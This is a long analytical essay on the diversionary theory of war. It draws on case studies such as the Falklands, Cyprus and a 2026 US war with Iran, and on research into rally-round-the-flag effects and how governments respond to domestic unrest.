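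Upp uses the same crisis to argue the opposite, that a secure junta chose to pull back. But a government that sends its fleet to attack has already accepted a large risk, even if it later agrees to mediation. Schenoni and colleagues also rely on prospect theory, but they apply it to national losses. They think Argentina's long decline relative to its neighbours, and a belief that others had taken its territory, made its leaders reckless whether or not their jobs were in danger.

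It is awkward for this account that the navy formally proposed an invasion of the Falklands in 1978 and the other two members of the junta voted against it, yet all three agreed in 1982. One difference was that General Leopoldo Galtieri, who became president in December 1981, had needed Anaya's support to get the job. According to recent historical work cited by Schenoni and colleagues, Galtieri accepted the navy's invasion plan in return.

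If this is right, domestic politics did influence the decision, but not through a need to distract an unhappy public. Galtieri gained office by agreeing to a war that the navy wanted, a private benefit that would have existed even if nobody had protested.

The usual story may better explain why Argentina stayed to fight. Planners had warned the junta that Britain might send a large fleet, but on 26 March Galtieri told his foreign minister that Argentina would never fight Britain. He had also told the general chosen to govern the islands that the invading force would leave by the end of the year. In the month between the landing and the first major fighting, the junta rejected several proposals that could have prevented a war. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, and Alexander Haig, the US secretary of state, thought the junta had stirred up so much enthusiasm that it could no longer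 back down.

Arquilla and Moyano Rasmussen disagree. They point out that on 14 April Lombardo openly told sailors that Argentina would have to give something up to reach an agreement. They think the junta could have gained politically from a compromise, but that seems optimistic, since Galtieri had told a crowd on 10 April that Argentina was ready for battle.

Trouble at home probably made the junta more willing to take risks, both in invading and in refusing to leave. But there is only weak evidence that a more popular junta would have left the islands alone.

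### Cyprus and the use of easy cases

*The Limits of Diversion* (Fravel 2010) found little support for diversionary theory in two cases that should have been easy for it to explain, Argentina's invasion of the Falklands and Turkey's 1974 invasion of Cyprus. Both governments had problems at home, and both fought over territory that their people cared about. If diversion can't explain these wars, it is less likely to explain wars where the domestic trouble was milder or the target meant less to the public.

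Even two cases can be informative. Suppose each easy case has an 80% chance of being diversionary if the theory is broadly right, and a 20% chance if it is mostly wrong. The chance that neither case is diversionary would then be 4% if the theory is right and 64% if it is wrong, so two clear failures would be strong evidence against it. However, the Falklands War is not a clear failure, because domestic politics played some part in it.

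Turkey's motives for invading Cyprus in 1974 are much clearer. Its prime minister, Bülent Ecevit, had led an unstable coalition since January, so a foreign success could plausibly have helped him. But on 15 July, Greek officers in Cyprus's National Guard overthrew the island's president, Archbishop Makarios, with the backing of the military government in Athens. They replaced him with Nikos Sampson, who had long fought to unite Cyprus with Greece. Turkey feared for the island's Turkish minority and did not want Greece to control an island so close to its southern coast.

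Ecevit flew to London to propose joint action under a 1960 treaty that made Britain, Greece and Turkey guarantors of Cyprus's independence. Britain refused, and Turkish troops landed on 20 July. A leader who wanted a war for domestic reasons would have had little reason to share the operation with Britain. Earlier Turkish governments had also come close to invading Cyprus in the crises of 1964 and 1967, so a more secure prime minister may well have done the same as Ecevit.

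A domestic motive is more plausible for Turkey's second offensive, which began on 14 August. By then Sampson had resigned and the military government in Athens had fallen, yet Turkish forces advanced until they held more than a third of the island. But Turkey also had military reasons to attack again, because its troops held only a small area and many Turkish Cypriots lived outside it. Ecevit resigned in September, hoping to turn his new popularity into an election victory, but the other parties would not agree to an early election. His resignation shows that he saw a political opportunity after the war, but it is weak evidence that he invaded to create one.

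### Russia in 1904 and Germany in 1914

The best-known statement of a diversionary motive comes from Russia. Before the 1904 war with Japan, the interior minister, Vyacheslav Plehve, supposedly told the war minister that Russia needed "a short victorious war" to hold back revolution. Russia had seen peasant revolts and mass strikes in the previous two years, so the motive is believable.

The remark comes from the memoirs of Sergei Witte, a former finance minister who was Plehve's bitter rival and wanted to blame others for the war. Plehve could not reply, because a revolutionary had assassinated him in July 1904.

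Japan also started the war, with a surprise attack on the Russian fleet at Port Arthur. If Plehve did say it, a wish for war may have made Russia bargain harder over Manchuria and Korea. But Russian leaders were confident they would win, which is enough to explain why they conceded so little. And one minister's remark wouldn't show what the tsar wanted.

The argument about Germany in 1914 is more serious. The Social Democrats became the largest party in parliament in 1912, which alarmed the conservative elite. Historians including Eckart Kehr and Fritz Fischer argued that Germany's foreign policy had domestic roots. Levy reports that in 1983 the historian David Kaiser described a broad consensus that German policy after 1897 was a response to the threat of socialism and democracy at home. But Gordon Craig complained that historians were neglecting diplomacy and assuming that domestic politics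 always came first.

An explanation of German policy over seventeen years may still fail to explain the decision in July 1914. In June, only weeks before the war, the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, told a Bavarian diplomat that some people expected a war to strengthen conservatives at home. He thought it would instead strengthen the socialists and topple many thrones. Germany's generals had a different reason to fight. They expected that Russia would soon be too strong to defeat, and this motive for preventive war would have existed without any unrest in Germany.

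The historian James Joll made a stronger claim about Germany's ally, Austria-Hungary, describing its foreign policy as wholly the product of its internal problems. Its leaders attacked Serbia because they blamed it for encouraging the empire's South Slavs to break away, not to distract people from problems at home. A war can have domestic causes without being diversionary, and a study that only counts wars after unrest would miss the difference.

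### The American strikes of August 1998

On 17 August 1998 President Bill Clinton admitted on television to a relationship with Monica Lewinsky, a former White House intern. Three days later American cruise missiles hit al-Qaeda camps in Afghanistan and a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan. Critics compared the strikes to *Wag the Dog*, a recent film in which a president's advisers fake a war to cover up a sex scandal. Others made the same comparison about the war against Iran in 2026.

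Clinton also had a strong foreign-policy reason to act. Al-Qaeda had bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania on 7 August, killing 224 people, and US intelligence expected its leader, Osama bin Laden, to be at one of the camps on 20 August. The 9/11 Commission, which investigated American efforts against al-Qaeda, reported in 2004 that Clinton had told advisers to ignore the scandal. They said they had based their advice only on national security, and the commission found no reason to doubt them.

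Officials would be unlikely to admit anything else, so a better test is what presidents did without such a scandal. Ronald Reagan bombed Libya in 1986 after an attack on a Berlin nightclub that American soldiers used. Clinton fired missiles at Iraq's intelligence headquarters in 1993 over a plot to kill former President George H. W. Bush. Both presidents were responding to something much less deadly than the embassy bombings, so Clinton would very probably have retaliated in 1998 even without the scandal.

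The choice of the Sudanese factory is harder to defend, because the evidence linking it to chemical weapons was weak. The scandal might have made Clinton more eager to hit a second target, but nobody has produced good evidence of this, and bad intelligence explains the choice at least as well.

### Picking cases and picking moments

Zhang asks why individual cases often seem to support the diversion claim when statistical studies have produced mixed results. The way researchers choose their cases probably explains part of this. Suppose that five of 100 governments facing serious unrest go to war, and that five of 100 calm governments do too, so unrest has made no difference to the rate of war. A researcher who studies only the five wars that followed unrest will still find that the leader faced trouble at home in every case.

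To avoid this mistake, researchers would also have to study the 95 troubled governments that stayed at peace, but there are few books about wars that didn't happen. Fravel's approach is a partial remedy, because a researcher who picks the cases that look most diversionary and still finds little diversion can't have been misled in this way. The study of eastern Ukraine reduced the problem by following one conflict through both quiet and violent periods.

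Case studies are best at establishing the order of events. A yearly count of protests and disputes would record Argentina's unrest and its invasion in the same year, but it wouldn't show that the fleet had sailed before the demonstration. Case studies are worse at establishing motive, because leaders who go to war for selfish reasons seldom write them down, and their rivals may falsely attribute such reasons to them, as Witte perhaps did to Plehve.

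Domestic politics may also determine when a government fights rather than whether it does. According to *The Year of the Malvinas*, the junta was determined to recover the islands before January 1983, the 150th anniversary of the British takeover. That deadline had no military value and appealed mainly to Argentine pride. Domestic politics may therefore have led the junta to act in 1982, though the incident on South Georgia determined the exact day.

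Timing can matter even when a government already intends to fight, because a delay can prevent the war. In 1978 the storm held up Argentina's attack on Chile just long enough for the Pope to intervene. The dispute outlasted the junta, and in 1984 an elected Argentine government accepted the Pope's compromise after voters approved it in a referendum. If trouble at home had led the junta to attack a few weeks earlier, in better weather, the two countries would probably have gone to war.

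## Does fighting abroad make a leader more popular?

A leader has little reason to start a diversionary war unless they expect voters to reward it. Some leaders might overestimate the reward and fight anyway, so evidence about voters can't rule out diversionary wars. But if conflicts seldom make leaders more popular, leaders who follow the polls should be less tempted to start one.

### The famous rallies

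In 1970 the political scientist John Mueller defined the rally effect, a short rise in a president's popularity after an international event. The event had to involve the United States, and particularly the president, directly and be "specific, dramatic, and sharply focused". According to Murray, Mueller distinguished this rise from the effect of a long war, which makes a president's popularity fall faster than it otherwise would. A president's popularity can therefore rise when a war begins and fall as the same war continues.

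*War with No Rally-Round-the-Flag* (Ramsay and Gallagher, 2026) lists the usual examples. Jimmy Carter's approval rose by 26 points after militants seized the US embassy in Tehran in 1979. George H. W. Bush's rose by about 30 points after the quick victory over Iraq in 1991, and George W. Bush's rose by 39, to 90%, after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

Two of these three rallies followed attacks on Americans, and Carter had not yet used force when his began. Those two are good evidence that Americans support their president after a foreign attack, but poor evidence that starting a conflict abroad makes a president more popular. Only the 1991 rally followed a war that the president had chosen to fight, and that war was a response to Iraq's invasion of Kuwait.

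In *I graphed every president's approval rating during "rally around the flag" events*, Morris (2026) used net approval, the share of people who approve minus the share who disapprove. From the Second World War onwards, only three conflicts clearly raised it by ten points or more: the Gulf War (29 points), the Second World War (19) and Iraq (17). Anyone who switches from disapproving to approving counts twice, so the Iraq figure could mean that only eight or nine people in a hundred changed their minds.

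### The average conflict

Early researchers thought a typical crisis added 5 to 7 points to a president's approval rating, but they had mostly studied famous crises. John Oneal, Bradley Lian, Anna Bryan and William Baker avoided this problem by using lists of events that others had compiled for other purposes. Murray reports their results.

| Study | Events | Average change in approval |
|---|---|---|
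| Lian and Oneal (1993) | Major US deployments of force without combat, 1950–84 | 0 points |
| Lian and Oneal (1993) | The well-publicised ones | 2 to 3 points at most |
| Oneal and Bryan (1995) | 41 crises, 1950–85 | 1.4 points |
| Baker and Oneal (2001) | Militarized disputes during a crisis but not during a war, 1933–92 | 3.5 points |

Most presidents would not notice a gain of 1.4 points, because chance alone can easily produce a 4-point difference between two polls of 1,000 people each. Baker and Oneal concluded that a president could not expect to gain more than 5 points even in the best circumstances. The exceptions were full-scale wars, about 2% of their cases, which consistently produced large rallies in support.

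According to *Rally 'round the flag effect*, an encyclopedia article, Terrence Chapman and Dan Reiter found that rallies were 8 to 9 points bigger when the UN Security Council supported the president's side. A leader who invents a quarrel to distract voters is unlikely to get that support. People seldom rally to a new crisis when their country is already at war.

### Patriotism or a silent opposition?

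One explanation for rallies is patriotism. A foreign threat makes people think of themselves as members of a nation rather than of a party, and the president is the nation's most visible leader.

Richard Brody doubted this because similar events had opposite effects. President Johnson's approval fell after North Korea seized an American ship and its crew in 1968, while President Ford's rose after Cambodia did the same in 1975. Brody argued that presidents control most of the information at the start of a crisis, so opposition politicians keep quiet or offer vague support. Journalists then have little criticism to report, and the public concludes that the president is doing well. If the opposition attacks the president from the start, there is no rally.

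The rally during the Gulf War was hard to explain this way. Suzanne Parker found that the war raised Americans' approval of Congress, trust in government and opinion of the economy, none of which should depend on whether Democrats were criticising Bush. The same thing happened on a larger scale after September 2001. Many researchers now combine the two explanations. They argue that patriotism starts a big rally and makes opposition politicians afraid to criticise the leader. The rally then fades as the threat recedes and the criticism resumes.

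Both explanations give a leader reason to doubt that a diversion would work. Patriotism raises support only if the threat concerns everyone, which is Coser's condition, and a small, safe conflict doesn't pose such a threat. Opponents stay silent only if they are afraid to criticise the leader, and they are least likely to fear an unpopular one.

### Surveys interrupted by disputes

Most of this evidence comes from the United States. *Natural Experiments of the Rally 'Round the Flag Effects Using Worldwide Surveys* (Seo and Horiuchi, 2024) tested the rally effect in 27 countries, using surveys that were under way when militarized interstate disputes began.

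A large survey can take weeks. If a dispute begins halfway through, some people have already said whether they approve of their leader and others have yet to be asked. Nobody chose the interview dates with the dispute in mind, so the two groups should otherwise be similar. If 50% of the first group approve and 46% of the second do, the dispute probably lowered the leader's approval by about 4 points. This is more convincing than comparing polls from different months, because other things, such as prices or scandals, may also have changed approval between them.

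Seo and Horiuchi applied this design to 46 disputes and 34,118 responses. On average, the disputes made leaders less popular, though the loss could be smaller in some circumstances. They concluded that voters generally punish leaders for such disputes and that leaders can't rely on the disputes to win support.

The average is much more reliable than the result for any single dispute. With about 740 responses per dispute, chance could easily shift one dispute's result by 7 points in either direction, if half the responses came before the dispute and half after. Chance could shift the average of all 46 by about 1 point, or somewhat more because people in the same country often react alike. The study therefore gives stronger evidence that disputes don't usually help leaders than it does about which ones do.

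The design also depends on the dispute coming as a surprise. If tension had been building for weeks, people in the first group may already have reacted to it. If interviewers reach cities before villages, the two groups also differ for reasons unrelated to the dispute. A survey that ends soon after a dispute begins can't show what people think three months later.

Most militarized disputes are so small that many voters may never hear about them, and a sample of 46 is unlikely to include many wars. This is the biggest limit on applying the evidence to the diversion claim. Seo and Horiuchi's result is strong evidence against the idea that a leader can gain from a minor clash, but it doesn't contradict Baker and Oneal's finding that full-scale wars bring large rallies.

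### How long does the gain last?

A rise in approval during a foreign crisis or war can fade before the next election, so a president who wanted to win an election with a war would have to time it very well. By the summer of 1980, Carter's approval had fallen back to about its level before the Iran hostage crisis, and he lost the election that November. George H. W. Bush's approval was below its pre-war level by November 1991, eight months after his victory in the Gulf, and he lost in 1992.

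The encyclopedia article also describes a 2019 study of ten countries from 1990 to 2014. The study found that when a country lost soldiers in a military intervention, voters rallied behind the governing parties for at least the first year but began to punish them after four and a half years.

Researchers disagree about how much the 1982 Falklands War contributed to Margaret Thatcher's landslide in 1983, the usual example of a war that won an election. David Sanders and colleagues estimated in 1987 that the war had added at most three percentage points to her party's support, for only three months, and attributed most of the party's recovery to the economy. Other researchers found a larger effect. In any case, Thatcher was defending British territory, while General Galtieri, who had started the war, lost power within days of Argentina's surrender.

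Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 is a better example for the diversion claim. The Levada Center, an independent Russian pollster, measured Vladimir Putin's approval at 65% in January 2014 and at over 80% for most of the next four years. Russians may not always answer such questions honestly, but researchers who used an indirect method in 2015 found that most of the support was genuine. Putin had taken land that many Russians already considered theirs, with hardly any fighting, while state television praised him, and few leaders will get a similar opportunity.

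Leaders ultimately want to stay in office, which is not the same as being popular. In a 1995 study of leaders whose countries fought wars between 1816 and 1975, Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Randolph Siverson concluded that going to war put a leader's hold on power at risk. Defeat and heavy losses increased the risk, while long experience in office protected authoritarian leaders more than democratic ones. Chiozza and Goemans likewise found that international crises made leaders more likely to lose office.

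Insecure leaders may be more likely to end up in wars, and some of them would have fallen anyway, so these studies could exaggerate the danger. War can also protect a leader without making him popular. After Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023, polls showed Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's party losing a large share of its support. But the mass protests against him stopped, some of his opponents joined an emergency government, and he stayed in office. Netanyahu didn't start that war, but his case shows a leader could have a domestic reason to prolong one even if it doesn't make him more popular.

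### Was the Iran War a diversion?

When the Iran War began in February 2026, President Trump was already unpopular and the midterm elections for Congress were eight months away. In *Trump's Gamble for Resurrection in Iran*, the political scientist Barbara Walter argued that the war made no strategic sense and that Trump had started it to stay in power. If Democrats won either chamber of Congress, they could block his plans and investigate him. A war might rally public support, draw attention away from other issues and make his critics look unpatriotic.

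Walter also thought Trump might want Iran to strike American soil, which would give him an excuse to claim emergency powers and perhaps delay the elections. She expected the gamble to fail without such an attack, because the war was already very unpopular.

Hurley's *Does U.S. public opinion support President Trump on the war in Iran?* lists five strategic aims that the administration gave for the war: to destroy Iran's missile programme, annihilate its navy, neutralise the armed groups it backed, keep it from getting a nuclear weapon and encourage Iranians to overthrow their government. The nuclear aim fitted badly with Trump's claim that the strikes of June 2025 had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme. Bad planning would explain so many aims, some of them hard to reconcile, as well as a hidden motive would. Leaders also start unwise wars for strategic reasons that they sincerely believe.

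Chatham House's *Trump, the polls, and the war with Iran* (2026) offers almost the opposite explanation to Walter's, in which Trump expected the war to hurt him politically but fought it anyway. In his first term, he called off a strike on Iran after the television host Tucker Carlson apparently convinced him that a war would ruin his chances of re-election. On this account, he could accept losing popularity in his second term for the sake of his legacy because he could not run again.

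Hurley's account of how presidents win support for a war also counts against the idea that Trump was seeking a rally in public opinion. George H. W. Bush spent months building a coalition and preparing the public before the Gulf War, and George W. Bush spent about six months making the case for invading Iraq. Trump did not do this work, which is the usual way to build such support.

He may still have expected one. Chatham House notes that before the 2012 election he repeatedly predicted that Barack Obama would attack Iran to improve his poll numbers. Public opinion had also recently moved in his favour over Venezuela. In December 2025, 21% of Americans supported using force to overthrow Venezuela's president. Three weeks later, after US forces had captured him, 40% did. Among Republicans, support rose from 43% to 78%.

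So Trump knew the theory and had some reason to think it would work, but nothing public shows that it influenced his decision. Polls taken after the attack can't settle the question either, because a president can want a rally in public support and not get one.

### The missing rally

The war does not appear to have produced a rally in support for Trump. In the *New York Times* average that Ramsay and Gallagher cite, his approval was 41% just before the attack and 39% on 7 April, when the two sides announced a ceasefire.

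Trump's approval was already declining before the war, but too slowly to mask an average rally of 3.5 points. It had fallen by only about 3 points in the previous five months, and at that rate it would have fallen by less than 1 point more by 7 April. To mask such a rally, other causes would have had to lower it about seven times as fast as before. Tariffs and violence by immigration officers were also hurting Trump, so the war may not have caused all of the fall that followed.

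Polls about the war itself show a similar pattern. In the first days, Fox News found Americans evenly split, but opponents outnumbered supporters in every other early poll that Ramsay and Gallagher reviewed. CNN found 41% in favour and Marist 44%. Pollsters found less support when they asked about a "war" than about "military action", so it is safest to compare polls from the same pollster. Quinnipiac found 40% support in early March and 30% in late July. Brookings' *The political consequences of the Iran war* (2026) averages several polls and finds that opposition led by 48% to 43% soon after the war began and by 58% to 38% in May.

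Democrats immediately called the attack a war of choice, and opinion split along party lines, as the silent-opposition theory predicts when the opposition speaks out. Nearly three months later, 90% of Democrats disapproved of how Trump had handled the war, while 73% of Republicans supported him, according to Cassier in *The myth of rally round the flag*. But Ramsay and Gallagher found that most people had made up their minds almost at once, which left politicians little time to influence them. Many had probably decided what they thought of Trump long before the attack.

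The prospect of peace did not raise his approval either. When the two countries signed a deal in June, his overall rating held at 37% in a poll reported by AP (2026). The deal soon collapsed, and his ratings fell again from late July after renewed strikes killed several Americans.

### The November elections

*US says it conducted defensive strikes against Iran* (Carter, 2026) reports that US forces struck Iran's Qeshm Island on 2 November, hours before voting began. *Donald Trump Just Did the Unthinkable* (Nash, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the United States had kept several other recent strikes from the public, while Trump was saying it had not done any fighting for months. Secret strikes could not have distracted voters, which suggests that the Qeshm strike was not an attempt to influence the vote either, despite its timing.

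*Renewed Strikes on Iran After Midterms* (Dragu, 2026) reports that military planners had also prepared heavier strikes for after the elections. By the autumn, the White House seems to have wanted to keep voters' attention off the war. This is weak evidence of what Trump hoped for in February, before he had seen how voters would react.

Republicans lost the midterms badly, leaving Democrats with 56 seats in the Senate and 259 or 260 in the House, according to Stanton's *How Trump's approval rating changed 4 weeks after midterm loss* (2026). Vice President JD Vance wrote that "the reason we lost is the war", and Trump called this "largely true" because the war had raised fuel prices, according to The Levant Files' *The Lame-Duck Window* (2026). Vance had opposed starting the war, so he had his own reasons to blame it.

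The war very probably made the Republicans' midterm defeat worse, but nobody can say exactly how many seats they lost because of it. *Exit Poll* (Thies, 2026) reports that 74% of voters in NBC's exit poll called the war a crucial or major factor in their vote. In a survey for the Associated Press, however, only about a third called it crucial, while roughly half said that of the cost of living. Many people who named the war would have voted Democratic anyway. A president's party also usually loses seats in midterm elections, and Trump's approval had been falling for months before the war began.

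The fighting continued after the elections. On 19 November the Senate voted 51 to 48 against a resolution to limit the war, and Trump said he would "see what happens after January 1", according to The Delaware Dispatch's *270 days, 23 U.S. dead, 2 carriers* (2026). Heavy bombing in the new year would fit Gaubatz's finding that democracies use force more readily soon after an election than just before one. The first attack did not produce a rally, and heavy bombing would be unlikely to produce one either, since people seldom rally to new fighting when their country is already at war.

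## What else do governments do when they face unrest?

A government facing unrest can arrest the protesters, meet some of their demands, turn the public against a minority, or settle a quarrel with a neighbour so it can concentrate on its own problems. A foreign conflict appeals to a leader only if it looks better than all of these, and it is often the most dangerous choice. These alternatives may explain why unrest rarely leads to war.

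### When a government can't afford the alternatives

Oakes (2012), in *Diversionary War*, treats foreign conflict as an alternative to repression and reform. Reform costs money, and repression requires dependable police and soldiers. In her theory, governments that are too poor to reform or repress effectively are the most likely to start a diversionary war. According to a review of the book in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, she expects "pauper" states to start more of these wars than "princely" ones, but expects both to stage smaller shows of force equally often.

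If she is right, studies that average over all governments understate the danger in a few of them. Suppose unrest raises the yearly chance of starting a conflict from 5% to 15%, but only in the 10% of governments that can neither reform nor repress. The average for all governments would rise only from 5% to 6%, which a researcher could easily miss.

A government too poor to pay for reform may also be too poor to fight a long war, but poverty is a weaker obstacle to seizing territory quickly. Argentina's junta, for example, did not expect to have to fight Britain for the Falklands.

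Oakes tested her theory with statistics as well as case studies. She concluded that wars do not calm unrest and that conflicts short of war make it worse. She may have found this partly because leaders choose diversion only when unrest is already severe and likely to keep growing whatever they do. *The Dividends of Diversion* is more optimistic about the political rewards, but only for leaders of mature democracies, and few of those countries are too poor to respond to unrest in other ways.

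One of Oakes's cases is President James Buchanan's decision in 1857 to send troops to Utah Territory. About 2,500 soldiers were to accompany the new governor replacing the Mormon leader Brigham Young. The United States was bitterly divided over slavery, and according to HistoryNet, the secretary of war, John Floyd, suggested sending troops to distract the public from slavery. Robert Tyler, a political ally, had also urged Buchanan to divert attention from the agitation over slavery with a campaign against the Mormons.

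Politicians seldom state a diversionary motive so openly, but neither man was the president. Buchanan's predecessor had already tried to replace Young, and Buchanan had approved a similar request for troops from the new governor of Kansas. Poll (1994), in *The Utah War*, blames misunderstandings for turning a change of governor into a year-long confrontation, and thinks a transcontinental telegraph line would almost certainly have prevented it. Whatever Buchanan intended, the expedition did not distract Americans from slavery for long, and the Civil War began less than four years later.

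### Repression

In January 2026 Iran's government responded to widespread protests by killing protesters. The New Republic's *A Truth From Iran to Minneapolis* (2026) put the death toll at 5,200 or more, and quoted an Amnesty International researcher who called it "a state-orchestrated massacre". Iran had long-standing enemies in Israel and the United States, but both were much stronger than Iran, and its government still had forces willing to shoot protesters.

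Some political scientists think governments facing unrest choose between repressing it and diverting attention from it with conflict abroad. Christopher Gelpi argued in 1997 that democracies choose diversion because they cannot easily repress. If so, governments that repress should have fewer foreign conflicts than others facing similar unrest.

Enterline and Gleditsch (1999), in *Threats, opportunity, and force*, tested whether leaders around the world used repression and foreign disputes as substitutes between 1948 and 1982. They found little sign of this. The two seemed largely independent, and leaders often combined them. For example, if the two are independent, governments facing unrest that repress in half of all years and have a foreign dispute in a fifth of them would do both in about a tenth. They would do both less often if one replaced the other. The study also found some evidence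 that conflict at home made foreign disputes more likely, so a government that represses may still be dangerous to its neighbours, as Russia was to Ukraine.

*Policy Selection in the Face of Political Instability* (Davies 2016) used news reports to follow governments month by month from 1990 to 2004. For every 100 acts of unrest, autocracies committed about 35 acts of repression and democracies about 17. Among states with a strategic rival, the figures were 41 for autocracies and 28 for democracies. Unrest did not make any type of government noticeably more hostile abroad, even towards a rival. Among states with a rival, repression was followed by less unrest in autocracies but more in democracies.

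Davies's method mainly captures how events in one month affect the next. It could detect a burst of threats or a border clash but could easily miss an invasion that took six months to plan. Amarasinghe, who also used monthly news reports, did find that unrest led to more hostile statements, so the result may depend on how researchers measure hostility.

A ruler who fears the army more than the public may try to prevent a coup, for example by dividing the armed forces into units that watch each other. Jonathan Powell (2014), in *Regime Vulnerability and the Diversionary Threat of Force*, argued that such precautions leave a leader with less reason and less ability to use conflict abroad as a diversion. Powell also expected autocrats to buy soldiers' loyalty with allowances. But Saddam Hussein took many precautions against a coup in Iraq and still invaded Iran and Kuwait.

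### Reform

In the summer of 1932 thousands of unemployed veterans camped in Washington to demand early payment of a bonus, and President Herbert Hoover sent the army to remove them. Franklin Roosevelt, who took office the next March when about a quarter of American workers had no job, relied much more on reform. His New Deal included public works, old-age pensions, unemployment insurance and stronger rights for trade unions. One of its agencies, the Works Progress Administration, employed about 8.5 million people over eight years.

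Roosevelt did not seek conflict abroad. He withdrew the last American marines from Haiti in 1934, and Congress passed laws meant to keep the country out of foreign wars. Unrest continued under the New Deal, with huge strikes in 1934 and 1937, but Roosevelt won re-election in 1936 with 46 of the 48 states, so he had little need to rally voters through a foreign conflict.

The New Deal fits Oakes's theory, because the US government could borrow enough to pay for reform. It shows that a government can face mass unemployment and years of unrest without starting a foreign conflict, though it does not prove that reform prevented a war, since most Americans already strongly opposed fighting abroad.

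Concessions can also encourage protesters to demand more. Davies found that concessions reduced unrest in democracies and autocracies generally, but increased it in those with a strategic rival, perhaps because opponents saw the concessions as a sign of weakness. But his measure of concessions is rough. It counts about four concessions for every act of unrest in democracies and six in autocracies, so it probably includes a lot of routine government business.

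### Turning on a minority at home

Jaroslav Tir and Michael Jasinski argued in 2008 that a leader can gain some of the same political benefits from using force against an ethnic minority at home as from a foreign war, with fewer obstacles. A minority usually has no army or allies, and the police may already be watching it. Tir and Jasinski found that governments in trouble were more likely to use force against minorities.

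Buchanan's expedition to Utah fits this idea better than it fits a theory of foreign war, because the Mormons were a religious minority in American territory. Attacks on a minority at home can be as deadly for the victims as a war, but a study that counts only conflicts between states would miss them and might conclude that the leader had not looked for a scapegoat.

### China's concessions to its neighbours

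A government may also respond to unrest by making peace abroad. Fravel called this "diversionary peace" in a 2005 study of China. After the Communists took power in 1949, China had 23 territorial disputes and offered substantial compromises in 17 of them. It usually received less than half of the disputed land. It made most of these offers when the government faced a serious threat at home.

| Trouble at home | China's share of what was in dispute |
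|---|---|
| Revolt in Tibet, 1959 | Burma 18%, Nepal 6% |
| Famine, and unrest in Xinjiang, early 1960s | Mongolia 29%, North Korea 40%, Pakistan 60%, Afghanistan none |
| Tiananmen protests, 1989 | Laos 50%, Vietnam 50%, Soviet Union 52% of the river islands |
| Separatist violence in Xinjiang, 1990s | Kazakhstan 22%, Kyrgyzstan 32%, Tajikistan 4% of the Pamir mountains |

China often got help with the unrest in return. Nepal let Chinese troops carry out limited operations against Tibetan rebels on its territory, and Kazakhstan later sent suspected separatists back to China. The timing also supports Fravel's explanation, because China had put off Nepal's request for border talks in 1956 but expressed interest in October 1959, after the revolt.

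The pattern has exceptions. Unrest does not explain three of China's compromises, and China made none during the chaos of the Cultural Revolution in the late 1960s. Fravel replies that China's leaders created that chaos themselves and that, at the height of it, the foreign ministry had stopped working. This explanation is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test.

*The myth of Chinese diversionary war* (Fravel, 2023) argues that Chinese leaders have rarely, if ever, started a conflict purely as a diversion. In 1989 Deng Xiaoping used violence against protesters and then improved relations with neighbouring countries. A stock market crash of almost 45% in 2015–16 did not lead to a violent crisis abroad either. When protests against Covid restrictions spread in November 2022, the police used mobile phone data to identify participants, and the protests lasted only a few days. A government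 that can end protests this quickly has less need to distract people with a conflict abroad.

But Fravel thinks unrest can make China quicker to use force for another reason. Its leaders fear other countries will take advantage of a weak China, so they may meet a challenge with force to show that it isn't weak. In 1960 China offered India a compromise over their border, but the talks failed. India then strengthened its positions there, and China attacked them in October 1962, while still recovering from famine and the revolt in Tibet. A senior Chinese general said that India had seen China as "weak and easily bullied".

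In that case, domestic trouble first encouraged a concession and later contributed to a war. The difference between deterrence and diversion matters for preventing the next conflict, because other governments can reassure leaders who fear looking weak, while leaders who want a fight will look for another pretext.

In *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures*, Beckley is more worried about a slowing Chinese economy. He looked at nearly a dozen great powers since the late nineteenth century that had grown fast for at least ten years before their growth fell by half or more. They typically cracked down at home and expanded abroad, partly because reform is expensive and slow to work. But he counts Japan's purchases of foreign companies from the 1970s as expansion, along with its conquests in the 1930s. Great powers also expand when their economies are growing quickly, so a list of slowing powers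 can't show that the slowdown caused the expansion.

Beckley warns more specifically that the most violent expansion came from authoritarian states that dominated their economies and were losing access to foreign markets. He thinks China increasingly resembles them.

China's record of compromise offers little reassurance about Taiwan, because China has never offered to compromise over territory it considers part of its Han Chinese homeland, which has included Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macao. Fravel's 2005 study described China's shelling in 1958, in its dispute with Taiwan, as perhaps the only clear case of radical politics at home making China belligerent. The political scientist Thomas Christensen argued that Mao wanted a crisis to mobilise people for the Great Leap Forward, his campaign of rapid industrialisation. Mao therefore had a domestic use for the conflict, but he was not trying to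 distract people from unrest.

An invasion of Taiwan today would be much riskier. According to the German Marshall Fund (2026), a war over Taiwan would risk causing serious social unrest in China and weakening Xi's authority. The Strategist's *Xi's Taiwan scorecard* (2026) says that Xi has generally put the regime's stability ahead of risky adventures, despite slowing growth and high youth unemployment. Unrest alone is therefore unlikely to lead China to invade. The risk would be greater if Chinese leaders saw an action by Taiwan or the United States as an attempt to exploit the unrest.

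### How unrest leads to war without diversion

Civil wars can spread across borders, and a researcher who only counts conflicts may mistake this for diversion. Kristian Gleditsch, Idean Salehyan and Kenneth Schultz found in 2008 that states with civil wars were more likely to have military disputes with other states. Most of the extra risk came from foreign governments intervening in the civil war, or from the government at war attacking rebels and their supporters across the border. Disputes over unrelated issues, which a leader looking for a distraction might choose, did not explain the increase.

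Unrest can lead to fighting between states without any leader needing to distract the public. In August 1959, Chinese troops pursuing Tibetan rebels clashed with Indian soldiers near Longju, although China needed quiet borders at the time. In 1971, Pakistan's army tried to crush an independence movement in East Pakistan, and millions of refugees fled to India. India supported the rebels, India and Pakistan went to war that December, and East Pakistan became Bangladesh.

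Unrest can also tempt a foreign government to attack, as Blainey argued. Iraq invaded Iran in September 1980, after Iran's revolution had led to purges of its army. The temptation is strongest when the country's weakness looks temporary, because the attacker then has a motive to strike before the country recovers, as in a preventive war.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran weeks after its government had killed the protesters. Trump had threatened to bomb Iran over the killings, as The New Republic noted in January, and his administration later said that one of its aims was to encourage Iranians to overthrow their government. The protests therefore gave Trump a public justification for war. They may also have convinced him that Iran's government was close to collapse.

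There is less reason to think that Trump would not have attacked without the protests. The United States and Israel had both attacked Iran in June 2025, when it faced no protests on that scale, and the dispute over its uranium remained unsettled. If Trump mainly wanted to help protesters overthrow the government, January would have been a better time to attack, although moving ships and aircraft into position can take weeks. The evidence that unrest influenced the decision would be stronger if records showed that advisers told Trump or Israel's leaders to strike while Iran's government was weak.

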